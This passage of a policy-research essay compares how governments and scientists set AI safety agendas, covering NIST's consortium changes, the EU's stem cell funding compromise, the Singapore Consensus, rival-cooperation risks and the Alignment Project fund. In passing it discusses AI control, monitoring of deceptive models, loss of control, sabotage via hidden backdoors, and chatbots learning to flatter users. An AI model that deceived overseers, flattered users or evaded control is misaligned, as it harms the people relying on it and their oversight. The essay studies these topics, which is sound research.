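| Fairness and discrimination | Agreement encouraged it | Removed from the agreement | Fairness absent from the public list of expertise |
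| Tracing and labelling AI content | In the agreement | Removed from the agreement | No task group of its own |
| Ideological bias | Not a stated priority | Priority in the agreement | No task group of its own |
| Chemical and biological risks | Task group | Focus of the renamed institute | Task group restarted |

Explainability and interpretability, which help researchers understand how a model reaches its answers, were on the list in 2023 and are still there. NIST now calls them "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability", because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies. Anyone who tracked NIST's research by counting uses of "artificial intelligence" would mistake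 the change of name for a collapse in the work.

It is hard to establish whether the members' research changed. NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance.

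### What Britain dropped

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few weeks before NIST changed its agreement. Meyer reports that the government explicitly ended the institute's focus on societal issues such as bias and the use of AI to spread disinformation. The institute would instead concentrate on severe risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

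Unlike the American government, the British one does not seem to have added a search for ideological bias, so the British case fits the concentration hypothesis better. But "security" is a flexible enough term to bring back a subject that a government has dropped. A study of how AI helps people spread false stories may sound like a societal issue when those people are domestic activists, and a security issue when they work for a foreign intelligence service. Lutnick's statement included malign foreign influence among the American institute's tasks three months after NIST had removed work on content provenance.

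### What the institutes have published since

Both institutes still test frontier models. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) attributes the administration's new interest partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. NIST's list of CAISI's other work in 2026 includes guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and an agreement to support testing when agencies buy AI. NIST also reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

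In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also reports that the White House had removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. Neither decision had much to do with what an AI should say, but a government's quarrel with a company can still harm work that everyone supports.

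CAISI has about $15 million this year, while its British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This difference reflects resources and access more than the change of mandate, since both governments had dropped work on bias.

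### How the changes bear on the two hypotheses

The cuts broadly fit the concentration hypothesis. Within weeks of each other, two governments dropped subjects on which their voters disagree and kept work on cyberattacks and weapons. But most of this evidence concerns the wording of mandates, not money or staff, and neither government has published a breakdown of spending by subject before and after the changes. If the consortium's members had done little work on fairness before March 2025, removing it from the agreement would have shifted few researchers to other subjects.

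Ideological testing fits the skew hypothesis only indirectly. Measuring a model's political slant gives developers a target, though it is not content control. A company that wants a government contract and whose model scores badly will probably adjust its post-training until the score improves. The company pays for this work, so the cost would never appear in CAISI's budget.

The skew hypothesis also predicts losses for honesty research and value learning, but the evidence is mixed. NIST still wants experts in interpretability, which researchers need to check whether a model is hiding something. It removed work on tracing and labelling content, which would have helped the public judge what they see. Research on honesty towards overseers thus did better than work that informs the public, and the same division might appear in a joint project. Neither institute's announcements contain evidence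 about value learning.

No government had to bargain with another over these changes, so they can't show what states would agree on. If Britain acted partly to stay on good terms with the United States, its decision might be an example of a powerful partner influencing an agenda without a vote, but the timing alone doesn't establish that motive.

In the American case, the Trump administration's opponents had no veto, so it could cut their priorities and add its own. If all the rivals had held a veto, they would have blocked work on ideological bias as well as work on fairness. Under Forethought's draft, the United States could likewise change a joint project's research agenda without other states' consent.

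## Embryonic stem cells in the European Union's research programmes

Members of the European Union have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether to spend any of their common research budget on human embryonic stem cells. These states had to settle their differences with one another before they could spend the money, unlike the American and British governments when they rewrote their institutes' mandates.

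Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the 200 or so types of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to repair tissue damaged by diseases such as Parkinson's. The European Commission's *European Citizens Initiative* (2014) explains that scientists take them from embryos left over from fertility treatment, which are four or five days old and contain about 100 cells. Taking the cells destroys the embryo. The cells then multiply almost without limit, forming a cell line that laboratories can freeze, copy and share, so one embryo can supply many laboratories.

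People who think human life deserves protection from conception object to destroying the embryo. Some also object to any later research on the cells, because it depends on that destruction. Supporters reply that clinics would otherwise throw the embryos away. National laws reflect the disagreement. In 2014, 18 member states allowed the research under conditions, three (Poland, Lithuania and Slovakia) banned it, and the rest had no specific law.

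### From stand-off to compromise

The Union pays for research through multi-year framework programmes. The Commission, the Union's executive, proposes and runs them. National ministers vote on them in the Council by qualified majority, which requires more than half the votes and gives large countries more weight.

Habeck's *EU settles stem cell research row* reports that in 2002 Ireland, Italy, Germany and Austria refused to support stem-cell funding, and that the dispute threatened to block the launch of the Sixth Framework Programme. Ministers postponed the decision that September. Until the end of 2003, the programme would pay for work on existing cell lines but not for new ones. Agence Europe's *Implementation of 6th framework programme may begin* reports that Italy voted against even this arrangement.

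The Commission then proposed funding new stem cell lines under strict conditions. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision amending decision 2002/834/EC* (2003) limited the source to leftover embryos that clinics had created before 27 June 2002, so the money could not encourage anyone to create more. The Commission argued that a joint project would use fewer embryos than national projects that duplicated each other's work. The European Parliament voted to drop the cut-off date but wanted adult stem cells, which come from developed tissue, to have priority, according to CORDIS's *EU funded embryonic stem cell research secures Parliament's backing*.

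Ministers met again on 3 December 2003. Italy, which chaired the meeting, proposed funding research only on stem cell lines that already existed. Agence Europe's *Council fails to adopt ethical framework for research into stem cells* (2003) counts four or five such lines in Sweden and two in Britain. Belgium and France had extracted cells but needed two more years to turn them into lines, so the proposal would have excluded their work. They opposed it, as did Britain, the Netherlands and Greece. At the last minute, the Commission offered to fund only later research on the cells, not their extraction from embryos. Times Higher Education's *Council washes its hands of embryonic stem cell research debate* (2003) reports that ministers would not discuss the offer. They accepted much the same terms in 2006.

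The freeze on new lines expired without an agreement, and the Commission began judging projects one at a time. An Irish minister told Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2004), that if a committee of national officials could not agree on a project, it went to the Council, which could reject the project only by qualified majority. Deadlock therefore favoured the research. The Commission still refused to fund the extraction of cells from embryos, according to CORDIS's *Commission clarifies its ethical framework for research*.

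The dispute resumed over the Seventh Framework Programme, for 2007 to 2013. Mallinder (2006) named seven countries that could together block the whole programme, worth about €50 billion. Stem-cell research had received only 0.4% of the Sixth Programme's health funding, according to CORDIS's *Stem cell compromise allows approval of FP7 by Council*.

On 24 July 2006, the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, ended the stand-off by stating that the Commission would not put forward projects that destroyed embryos, but could still fund later research steps that used the cells. Germany's minister, who had opposed any financial incentive for "the killing of embryos", accepted this, and Italy then did too. Austria, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Slovakia voted against, but without Germany and Italy they had too few votes to block the programme.

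In *EU won't stop funding stem cell research*, Pincock quotes the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who called it "rather irrational" to pay for research on the cells but not for obtaining them. The rule is hard to defend from either moral position. If destroying the embryo is wrong, using the cells looks like complicity, and if it isn't, there is no reason to refuse to fund it. But each side could defend the result to its voters. A German minister could say that no European money paid for destroying embryos, and a British one could say that the research would continue.

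### What the common budget may pay for

Horizon 2020, the programme for 2014 to 2020, kept the same rule. The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2014).

| Activity | Can the common budget pay? |
|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning, heritable changes to human genes, or creating embryos for research | No |
| Taking stem cells from leftover embryos | No |
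| Research on existing embryonic stem-cell lines | Yes, where national law allows it and the project passes every review |
| Research on adult stem cells | Yes, where national law allows it |

The first exclusion is in Article 19 of the regulation. The second, which ministers had fought over for years, is only in an accompanying Commission statement. In it, the Commission promises not to submit projects "which destroy human embryos" to the committee of member states. The wording in the 2006 compromise was "intended to destroy", so the later version is slightly stricter.

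Suppose laboratories in Sweden and Poland apply together to grow nerve cells from an embryonic line. Independent scientists first decide whether the project needs embryonic cells. Ethics reviewers then check it against European principles and the law of each country where the work will take place. The individual project also needs approval from the member states' committee and, before work starts, from a national or local ethics committee. Only the Swedish laboratory could then receive money for work on the cells, because Poland bans that work, although Polish taxpayers contribute to the budget.

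The rule has no cut-off date for cell lines. If a Swedish laboratory derives a new line with Swedish money, a European project can use it. This leaves an indirect incentive to destroy embryos, since European grants create demand for lines that somebody else has to pay for.

Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets out the ethical limits of the current programme, Horizon Europe. Applicants must state whether they will derive embryonic stem cells directly from embryos within the project. Projects that will do so are not eligible.

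### The campaign to end the funding

European citizens can ask the Commission to propose a law if they collect a million signatures. One of Us, a campaign to protect embryos, collected 1,721,626. Italy and Poland supplied almost exactly half of them, while Britain fell short of its national threshold. The campaign wanted the Union to stop funding any research that used embryonic stem cells, including work on existing lines. It also wanted to stop development aid from paying for abortion, so the signatures don't measure opposition to stem-cell research alone.

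The Commission refused in May 2014. Its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative "One of us"* (2014) argued that existing rules already kept European money from paying for the destruction of embryos, and that elected representatives had only just approved those rules. The Parliament had passed Horizon 2020 by 533 votes to 29, and no government had voted against it in the Council, though these were votes on the entire programme. The organisers challenged the refusal in the European courts with One of Us' *Application* (2014) and lost.

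The campaign also prompted the Commission to publish what it had spent on embryonic stem-cell research since 2007.

| Type of funding, Seventh Framework Programme | Projects | Millions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative health research | 27 | 157 |
| European Research Council grants | 10 | 19 |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie actions, which support researchers' training and careers | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 61 | 199 |

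The collaborative projects received 2.6% of the Union's spending on health research in those years, according to Progress Educational Trust's *EU Commission rejects petition to stop funding embryonic stem cell research*.

### Whether the rule skewed the research

Embryonic projects seem to have become a larger part of the Union's stem-cell research, whereas their share should have shrunk if the dispute had pushed scientists towards uncontroversial cells. Partway through the Sixth Programme, 2 of its 25 stem-cell projects (8%) used human embryonic cells, according to Progress Educational Trust. In the Seventh Programme's health research, 27 of 87 did (31%). In 2006, the Commission had expected adult cells to remain about as dominant as they were.

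These figures are rough. The count of 25 predates the Sixth Programme's last grants. Analytica-world's *Europe challenges USA in stem cell research* describes one later award, ESTOOLS, a €12 million project on embryonic stem cells led from the University of Sheffield. The Seventh Programme's figures include whole projects even if only part of the work used embryonic cells. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the true trend to be a decline.

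Adult cells received most of the money throughout, but that isn't good evidence of skew, because by 2003 scientists had studied adult cells for more than twenty years and already used them in treatments, but had grown human embryonic stem cells for only five. The extra reviews may also have discouraged some applicants, since a researcher who could use either kind of cell had a reason to choose the one that needed fewer approvals. The figures can't show how many chose adult cells for this reason.

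The arrival of a third kind of cell makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. In August 2006, a month after the compromise, Japanese researchers reported reprogramming ordinary mouse cells to behave much like embryonic ones, and human versions followed in 2007. Scientists everywhere then had a reason to use reprogrammed cells, whatever rules governed their funding. By 2014, nearly all the Union's recent embryonic stem cell projects also included work on reprogrammed cells.

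The compromise probably didn't cause that change, since it continued a practice the Commission already followed. It also excluded funding only for extracting cells, so a laboratory with an existing cell line had no new reason to abandon it. A better test would compare European projects with nationally funded ones in countries that paid for every step. If both groups adopted reprogrammed cells at the same rate, the cause was probably scientific.

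Reprogramming also depended on the disputed research. Shinya Yamanaka, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, said his field had advanced quickly because it could apply methods from embryonic cells. If the Union and other funders had excluded all embryonic work from the start, they might have delayed reprogramming, which opponents of that work now recommend as an alternative.

The excluded step, deriving new stem cell lines from embryos, continued with other funding. The Commission reported in 2014 that EU-funded projects had created no new embryonic lines. Yet the *European human embryonic stem cell registry*, a project that began in 2007, described a growing number of laboratories in Europe and elsewhere as deriving them. National governments, charities or companies must have covered the cost, though the registry's description doesn't give their shares. The Union paid about €1 million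 for the registry, which helps scientists find existing lines instead of destroying more embryos. Its coordinator was in Germany, which had led the campaign for tighter limits.

It is harder to tell whether progress suffered. Pincock also quotes Anthony Hollander of the University of Bristol, who thought the compromise satisfactory because only a few centres would derive new lines anyway. This is plausible because many laboratories can share one line. By 2014, treatments based on the cells were in clinical trials in Britain and France, and the Commission reported that the number of publications on the cells had held steady. These facts don't show how much faster the field might have moved if European money had funded every step.

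A complete ban would probably have done more damage. Scientists who supported One of Us wrote in *Human Embryonic stem cells* that the research would "probably be in trouble" without European funding. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Academy supports statement on EU funding for stem cell and reproductive health* shows that research organisations on the other side also expected harm. Both sides had reasons to stress how much the money mattered, but their agreement is notable.

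The common budget may have weakened national restrictions. European Sources Online's *EU's stem cell decision sounds alarm bells in Germany* (2006) describes warnings that Germany's limits would leave its scientists and industry behind.

### What carries over to an AI project

A joint AI project could also split a disputed line of research at the step members object to. For example, it could fund general methods for teaching a model to refuse requests, but leave each government to write and pay for its own list of forbidden political subjects. The common budget would then pay for protection against biological attacks but not for any government's censorship, although a government could still use the shared methods to censor.

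The Commission's old voting rule might help to protect honesty research, because one offended government can't stop a project when opponents need a qualified majority. This protection applies only after members have agreed on the overall budget. Before that, a dispute over a tiny share of the money can delay everything else, as it did in 2002 and 2006. Members of an AI project might then abandon a small honesty programme to get a large training run approved.

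Governments may also find a candid AI harder to tolerate than stem cell research in another country. Poland could ban embryonic research at home while Swedish scientists continued it, and the Swedish work did not threaten the Polish government's hold on power. A government that censors its citizens might object to research on AI honesty no matter who paid for it.

The biggest difference is that excluded stem cell research can continue elsewhere more easily than excluded alignment research could. Deriving a cell line is relatively simple, and a country that pays for it can share the result with many laboratories. Training a frontier model costs far more, and Forethought's plan would ban members from doing it outside the joint project. To give national researchers anything comparable to a shared cell line, the project would have to let them work on the joint model, even for research that some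 members had refused to fund.

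## Research agendas written across borders

Scientists from rival countries have agreed on what a shared AI research budget should pay for, although no group of rival governments has a budget like the one European Union members share. Their main list of priorities is the Singapore Consensus, which grew out of conferences that Singapore organised. The first edition followed a meeting in April 2025. A revised edition appeared in July 2026, with Casper and Mindermann among its lead writers.

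More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revision. Some work for American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others for Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from an American government agency. If value disputes skew a shared agenda, a document all these people could accept might show it.

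### How the contributors reached agreement

The writers started with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 29 governments, and from other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending a two-day conference in May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Five of the committee's members work at Chinese institutions and four at American ones.

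The aim was to record what a varied group of researchers broadly agree on. A writer with that aim has little reason to fight for a subject that a few contributors dislike, and can avoid conflict by shortening the passage or dropping it. The effect may resemble a veto, though nobody formally has one. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement and acknowledge that some contributors would rank the objectives differently. They don't describe those disagreements, so readers can't tell from the finished text whether somebody proposed a chapter on censorship and gave up on it.

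The 2026 edition divides research into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model helps people plan a cyberattack. Development covers deciding how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it behaves that way. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that the other three don't prevent, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or pooling incident reports.

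The first edition had only the first three areas. Casper and Mindermann gave resilience its own chapter because incidents kept happening despite efforts to prevent them. They also expanded the coverage of AI agents, which act with little human oversight, and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimate that open-weight models are now 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. None of the changes they describe came from a dispute about values. If a joint project's agenda shifted towards data filtering, an observer would have to rule out causes like these before attributing the shift to politics.

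The Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes research on policy. It therefore leaves out much of what members of a joint project would argue about, such as who writes the model's constitution. Casper and Mindermann also point out that they wrote in English and that most people have no part in this conversation, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI.

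### How much space each line of research gets

Counting words gives a rough idea of what the contributors wanted to emphasise. The main report's four chapters contain 44 passages with their own headings. All the words in a passage are counted under the line of research it mostly concerns, except for introductions, summary boxes and citations, which are left out. Of the 44 passages, 19 fit one of seven lines of research. The other 25 concern subjects such as benchmarks, company procedures, computer hardware and identity systems for agents.

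| Line of research | Passages | Words (rounded) | Share of the 19 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, filtering and unlearning | 6 | 780 | 27% |
| Testing for misuse and worst-case harm | 4 | 590 | 20% |
| Shutdown and loss of control | 1 | 430 | 15% |
| Monitoring and containment | 4 | 420 | 15% |
| Honesty and faithful reasoning | 2 | 300 | 10% |
| Value learning | 1 | 210 | 7% |
| Pluralism and contested values | 1 | 160 | 6% |

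(Unlearning means training a model to lose knowledge or skills it already has, so it serves the same purpose as filtering the data beforehand.)

The figure for value learning overstates its coverage. Most of that passage describes what goes wrong when a system pursues a badly written goal, such as chatbots that learn to flatter their users. Only two sentences, about 50 words, discuss systems that infer what people want.

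Some passages could go under a different heading. One of the six on refusal and filtering is about where developers should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It discusses laboratory protocols that can serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and criminals who split a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts, but not political subjects. Drawing that line still sounds like a question about contested values, and moving the passage to pluralism would nearly double the space for that line of research, to about 310 words. Refusal and filtering would keep 630, still the most of any line.

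The list as a whole fits the concentration hypothesis better than the skew hypothesis. Content control has the most space, and honesty and value learning together have about two-thirds as much, which seems to support the skew hypothesis. However, almost all the content that contributors want to control is content that every government would want to control. Their examples are biological weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children and "nudification", in which a model undresses someone in a photograph. Testing, loss of control and monitoring account for another half of the words.

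Length is also a poor measure of importance. A passage may be long because researchers have published a lot on the subject, or because the writer enjoyed it. The passage on loss of control is the longest of the 19 partly because it has to explain several ways it can happen, including one in which AI systems slowly gain economic and political influence.

The report's main text never uses the word "corrigibility". It mentions shutdown only briefly, as one of several behaviours to test for, although a companion report on agents includes "interruptibility" among its ten principles. Corrigibility is therefore less prominent than the concentration hypothesis would suggest, even though the contributors clearly worry about losing control.

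### What the Consensus does with disagreement

Casper and Mindermann call human disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". They are right in the sense that no technique can establish which country owns the islets. But researchers could study procedures for living with disagreement. Casper and Mindermann mention voting, methods that encourage dialogue, and checks on whether a model's specification respects the law.

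These suggestions leave the hardest choices to someone else. The result of a vote on the islets depends on who can vote, just as the hypothetical jury's answer depended on how many of its members were Korean. Respecting the law doesn't help when laws conflict, as they might if a model had to satisfy both China's content standard and the American order on ideological neutrality. The report comes closest to addressing who controls the model in the same passage's warning against "pluralism washing", in which a technical fix for differing values distracts people from deeper problems of bias and power.

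Censorship doesn't come up in the main text, though some passages cover related subjects. One recommends monitoring users to find those who are malicious or vulnerable, and notes that this might produce false alarms or hinder people who test models for safety. It doesn't mention that a government could use the same monitoring to find dissidents.

Another passage recommends that developers share filters for training data because none of them benefits from training on bioweapon protocols or images of child abuse. This is a good argument for those two subjects, but it would fail for historical accounts of a massacre, which one member might want to remove and another might insist on keeping. The report does not discuss how to keep a shared filter limited to the subjects everyone agrees on.

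Casper and Mindermann identify work that competitors could share while giving up little, including thresholds for unacceptable risk, filters for training data, managing the risks of open-weight models, reporting incidents, and hardware that lets a country prove it is keeping an agreement. Their examples don't include honesty, value learning or pluralism, though they say the report doesn't mark every such area.

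A note for policymakers at the front of the report narrows the agenda further. It sorts the research into seven areas that officials might fund, such as biological security and child safety, and refers readers to the relevant sections. It cites the section on training data and filters for three of the areas, but never cites the section on truthfulness and honesty, and it omits pluralism. Honesty appears only in the area on loss of control, as honest chains of thought for overseers to monitor.

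The section on truthfulness also says future work should balance honesty against the risk of providing harmful information, a qualification that members could use in an argument. The balance is easy to strike for a nerve gas recipe. But China's content standard counts "false and harmful information" as a violation of core socialist values, so a Chinese official and an American researcher could both endorse the sentence and mean very different things by it.

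### Why a list of priorities is not a budget

The contributors took part as individuals, so a Huawei engineer's agreement commits neither Huawei nor the Chinese government. They also had to give up little to agree, because they could include another line of research by adding a paragraph, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget would have to take money from other research to fund it.

They also didn't have to release a model together. Scientists can call a disagreement unsolvable and move on, but the first users in Seoul and Tokyo would ask a joint project's model about the islets. Someone would have to decide how it answers and pay for the training. The Consensus may therefore overstate how much a real project's agenda would concentrate on common dangers.

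Governments might also spend more on honesty research than the Consensus suggests, because the allies in Forethought's plan would have a contractor to supervise, which the Consensus's contributors did not. Scientists' recommendations can't show how much that supervision would matter to a finance ministry.

Casper and Mindermann themselves doubt that a lack of research is always the main obstacle to safety. They say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but companies lacked enough incentive to use them. A joint project could fund all the research the Consensus recommends and still release an unsafe model because its managers were in a hurry.

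### Research that rivals can safely share

Rivals may also leave a subject off a shared agenda because working on it together would endanger them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this danger and distinguishes coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus is coordination by that definition. A joint project would be collaboration, which gives each side many more chances to learn the other's secrets.

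Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, as RLHF did by making models more useful as well as better behaved. A rival may gain more from the work than its partner does. The work may expose secrets about something other than AI, for example if researchers need details of a country's computer networks to estimate how well an AI could attack them. Finally, a partner may use its access to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

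They then apply these risks to four areas in which people have proposed cooperation.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if checks cover only facts both sides know | Possible, such as details of chips and data centres | Backdoors that let a country fake compliance |
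| Protocols and good practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | States may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps small | Less likely, because partners can see what happens on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misused computing power and backdoors |
| Evaluating models | Unlikely directly | Methods for drawing out abilities can improve a rival's model | High for subjects such as cyberattacks | Access to the models under test |

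Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't want rivals to avoid the other two. They reason that confirming a claim can reveal less than discovering a fact. If a country says it trained a model on a particular set of data, an inspector can check that claim without learning anything new about the data, but an evaluator who tries to find out what the model was trained on may learn a great deal.

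Arms control offers precedents. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with cameras of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared safety technology directly with the Soviet Union, giving it basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons themselves.

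Protocols are safe to work on because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and a shared procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

Evaluation research is harder to share because a rival can learn from a good test. To find out how dangerous a model is, researchers try to get its best performance, and the techniques they use may also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A government might hesitate to share the next such technique.

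### When safe research is contested, and shared research is unsafe

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would expose a country to harm, but they barely consider value disputes. The two considerations often support opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate.

For example, they suggest that rivals could avoid revealing secrets by evaluating whether models produce false or biased content. This makes sense for security, since nobody has to disclose anything about weapons. But the United States and China would probably disagree more about this kind of evaluation than any other. CAISI could decide alone which of DeepSeek's claims were misleading, but a joint team would have to agree on which claims were misleading before it could write any questions.

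Verifying whether a picture or video came from an AI is another example. Bucknall and colleagues consider it suited to cooperation, and it reveals little about anybody's weapons. Yet NIST removed similar work from its consortium's agreement in 2025, apparently for domestic political reasons.

The conflict is clearest in protocols. They rank among the safest areas, but Bucknall and colleagues also warn that they could become more politicised than the other three, and that political pressure might reduce the scientific quality of the results. A standard on "responsible" AI reveals no secrets, so security officials would have no reason to stop diplomats from arguing about the word for years.

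Everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists make a pathogen, but research on the subject can be dangerous to share. A realistic test has to contain some of the knowledge that the tester wants to keep from terrorists. A rival could also learn from it what the tester's own scientists can do. Casper and Mindermann describe better evaluations of dangerous capabilities as an area of shared global interest, so they seem more optimistic here than Bucknall and colleagues. Both could be right if rivals exchange general methods and keep the dangerous questions to themselves.

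Rivals will therefore fund a research line together only if no member objects strongly to its results and no member fears what the others would learn from it. Incident reporting might meet both conditions. Biological testing meets the first more easily than the second, and the reverse is true of testing for political bias. The concentration hypothesis includes only the first condition, so its estimate of how much research on shared dangers a joint project would do may be too high.

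The second test is easier for allies. Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal already share sensitive information with one another, and all the members would have paid for the same model. If China bought in later, disagreements about values would deepen and fear of espionage would grow at the same time. If joint research then shrank, observers couldn't easily tell which had caused it.

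Scientists have often worked together while their governments were rivals. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China became the most common foreign partner for Americans working on AI safety. But most American safety papers still have no foreign authors, and writing an academic paper usually requires much less access than working on a frontier model.

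The agreement between the Consensus and the 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on both. Mindermann is a lead writer of one and a co-author of the other. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, co-wrote the paper, sits on the Singapore steering committee and chairs the review from which the Consensus took many of its proposals. He also advises the Alignment Project, the largest source of funding discussed here.

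### The Alignment Project's money and agenda

The Alignment Project is an international fund launched in 2025 and led by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose remit the government had already narrowed to security risks. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some projects also received computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

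The fund's 16 backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as charities and companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the grants went to projects in eight countries. The fund is a small example of several governments paying for alignment research together, although they don't build a model together.

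These governments are unlikely to disagree about political speech as sharply as China and the United States do. If value disputes kept honesty research and value learning off the Singapore list, a fund with like-minded backers should support more of both.

The fund's goals are narrower than those of the Consensus. Under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects must address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. Research on whether a chatbot tells the public the truth about history would qualify only if it also helped answer one of these questions.

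The agenda's main subjects fit the categories from the Singapore count as follows.

| Part of the agenda | What it studies | Closest line of research |
|---|---|---|
| AI control | Restricting and checking systems that may be unsafe | Monitoring and containment |
| Scalable oversight and debate | Checking work that people can't easily judge | Monitoring and containment |
| Benchmark design | Tests of oversight and of models that may deceive | Monitoring, and honesty |
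| Cognitive science | Errors in the human judgements used for training | Value learning |
| Learning theory | Why training sometimes produces the wrong behaviour | Partly value learning |
| Economic and game theory | Incentives for AI agents that act strategically | None of the seven |

The value-learning work is about capturing human judgement accurately, rather than deciding whose judgement to use. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes how labellers' limited attention, biases and moral blind spots can mislead a model. If a tired labeller approves a wrong answer, the model learns to give wrong answers that look good to tired people. Every backer would want to fix that. *Cognitive Science* doesn't discuss the separate problem of whether the labellers should be Korean or Japanese.

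UK AISI's *Learning Theory* comes closer, because it refers to aligning AI with "complex human values". But it is mainly about the risk that a system may do well in training and then behave dangerously in a new situation. Researchers could make progress on that problem without deciding whose values the system should have.

The work on honesty is similar. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* includes tests for deceptive models among its aims. Such tests would help overseers catch a system that lies to them. They might also help the public, since a method that detects lies about a failed task may also detect lies about a massacre. But none of the agenda's goals depends on this second use.

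How much honesty research the fund supports depends largely on how one classifies debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge, who may be a person, decides between them. UK AISI says many of its alignment questions focus on debate and other forms of scalable oversight. These methods are meant to get true answers from systems that know more than the judge, so it is reasonable to call this honesty research. The passage on scalable oversight in the Singapore count would then have to move to honesty as well, raising honesty from 10% to 16% of the words.

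By that broader definition, the fund probably emphasises honesty more than the Consensus does, and at least two of the six subjects on its agenda are value learning. Neither content filtering nor refusal training is on the agenda. This is roughly what we would expect from like-minded funders if the skew hypothesis were true.

There are two simpler explanations, however. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the fund deliberately chose subjects it thinks the field underrates. Companies already fund refusal training because their products need it, so the fund has good reason to leave it out. The fund also concentrates on misaligned AI, whereas the Consensus also covers criminals and terrorists, and refusals and filters are an obvious defence against them. Both explanations would hold even if the backers disagreed about everything else.

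The agenda is also only a rough guide to what the grants funded. UK AISI invited proposals that addressed its questions but didn't match a listed problem, and reviewers may have preferred some subjects to others. A better test would be to sort the 60 projects by subject and add up the money each subject received, particularly if the same people also sorted the rejected applications. That could show whether the backers turned down work on contested values or received no such proposals.

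Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers are among four Canadians with grants under the fund, and that the Canadian safety institute's own research programme pays for them. Canada can thus support the common fund while its money goes to Canadian scientists, an arrangement that resembles the European Space Agency's optional programmes. This may let each government favour subjects it likes without having to persuade the others.

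It is too early to know whether the backers' priorities will change the agenda. In February 2026, the British government promised a second round of grants for that summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

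## An East-West research institute in the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies jointly funded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Organisations from twelve countries founded it in October 1972, and it was based in Laxenburg, near Vienna.

The idea for the institute came from Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) reports that American officials hoped more contact with the West would soften the Soviet system or make its collapse safer. They needed a subject that communist governments would also want to study. Johnson's adviser Francis Bator suggested management, because every advanced economy had factories, hospitals, underground railways and polluted water to manage. The Soviet government was interested because it wanted to learn American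 planning methods.

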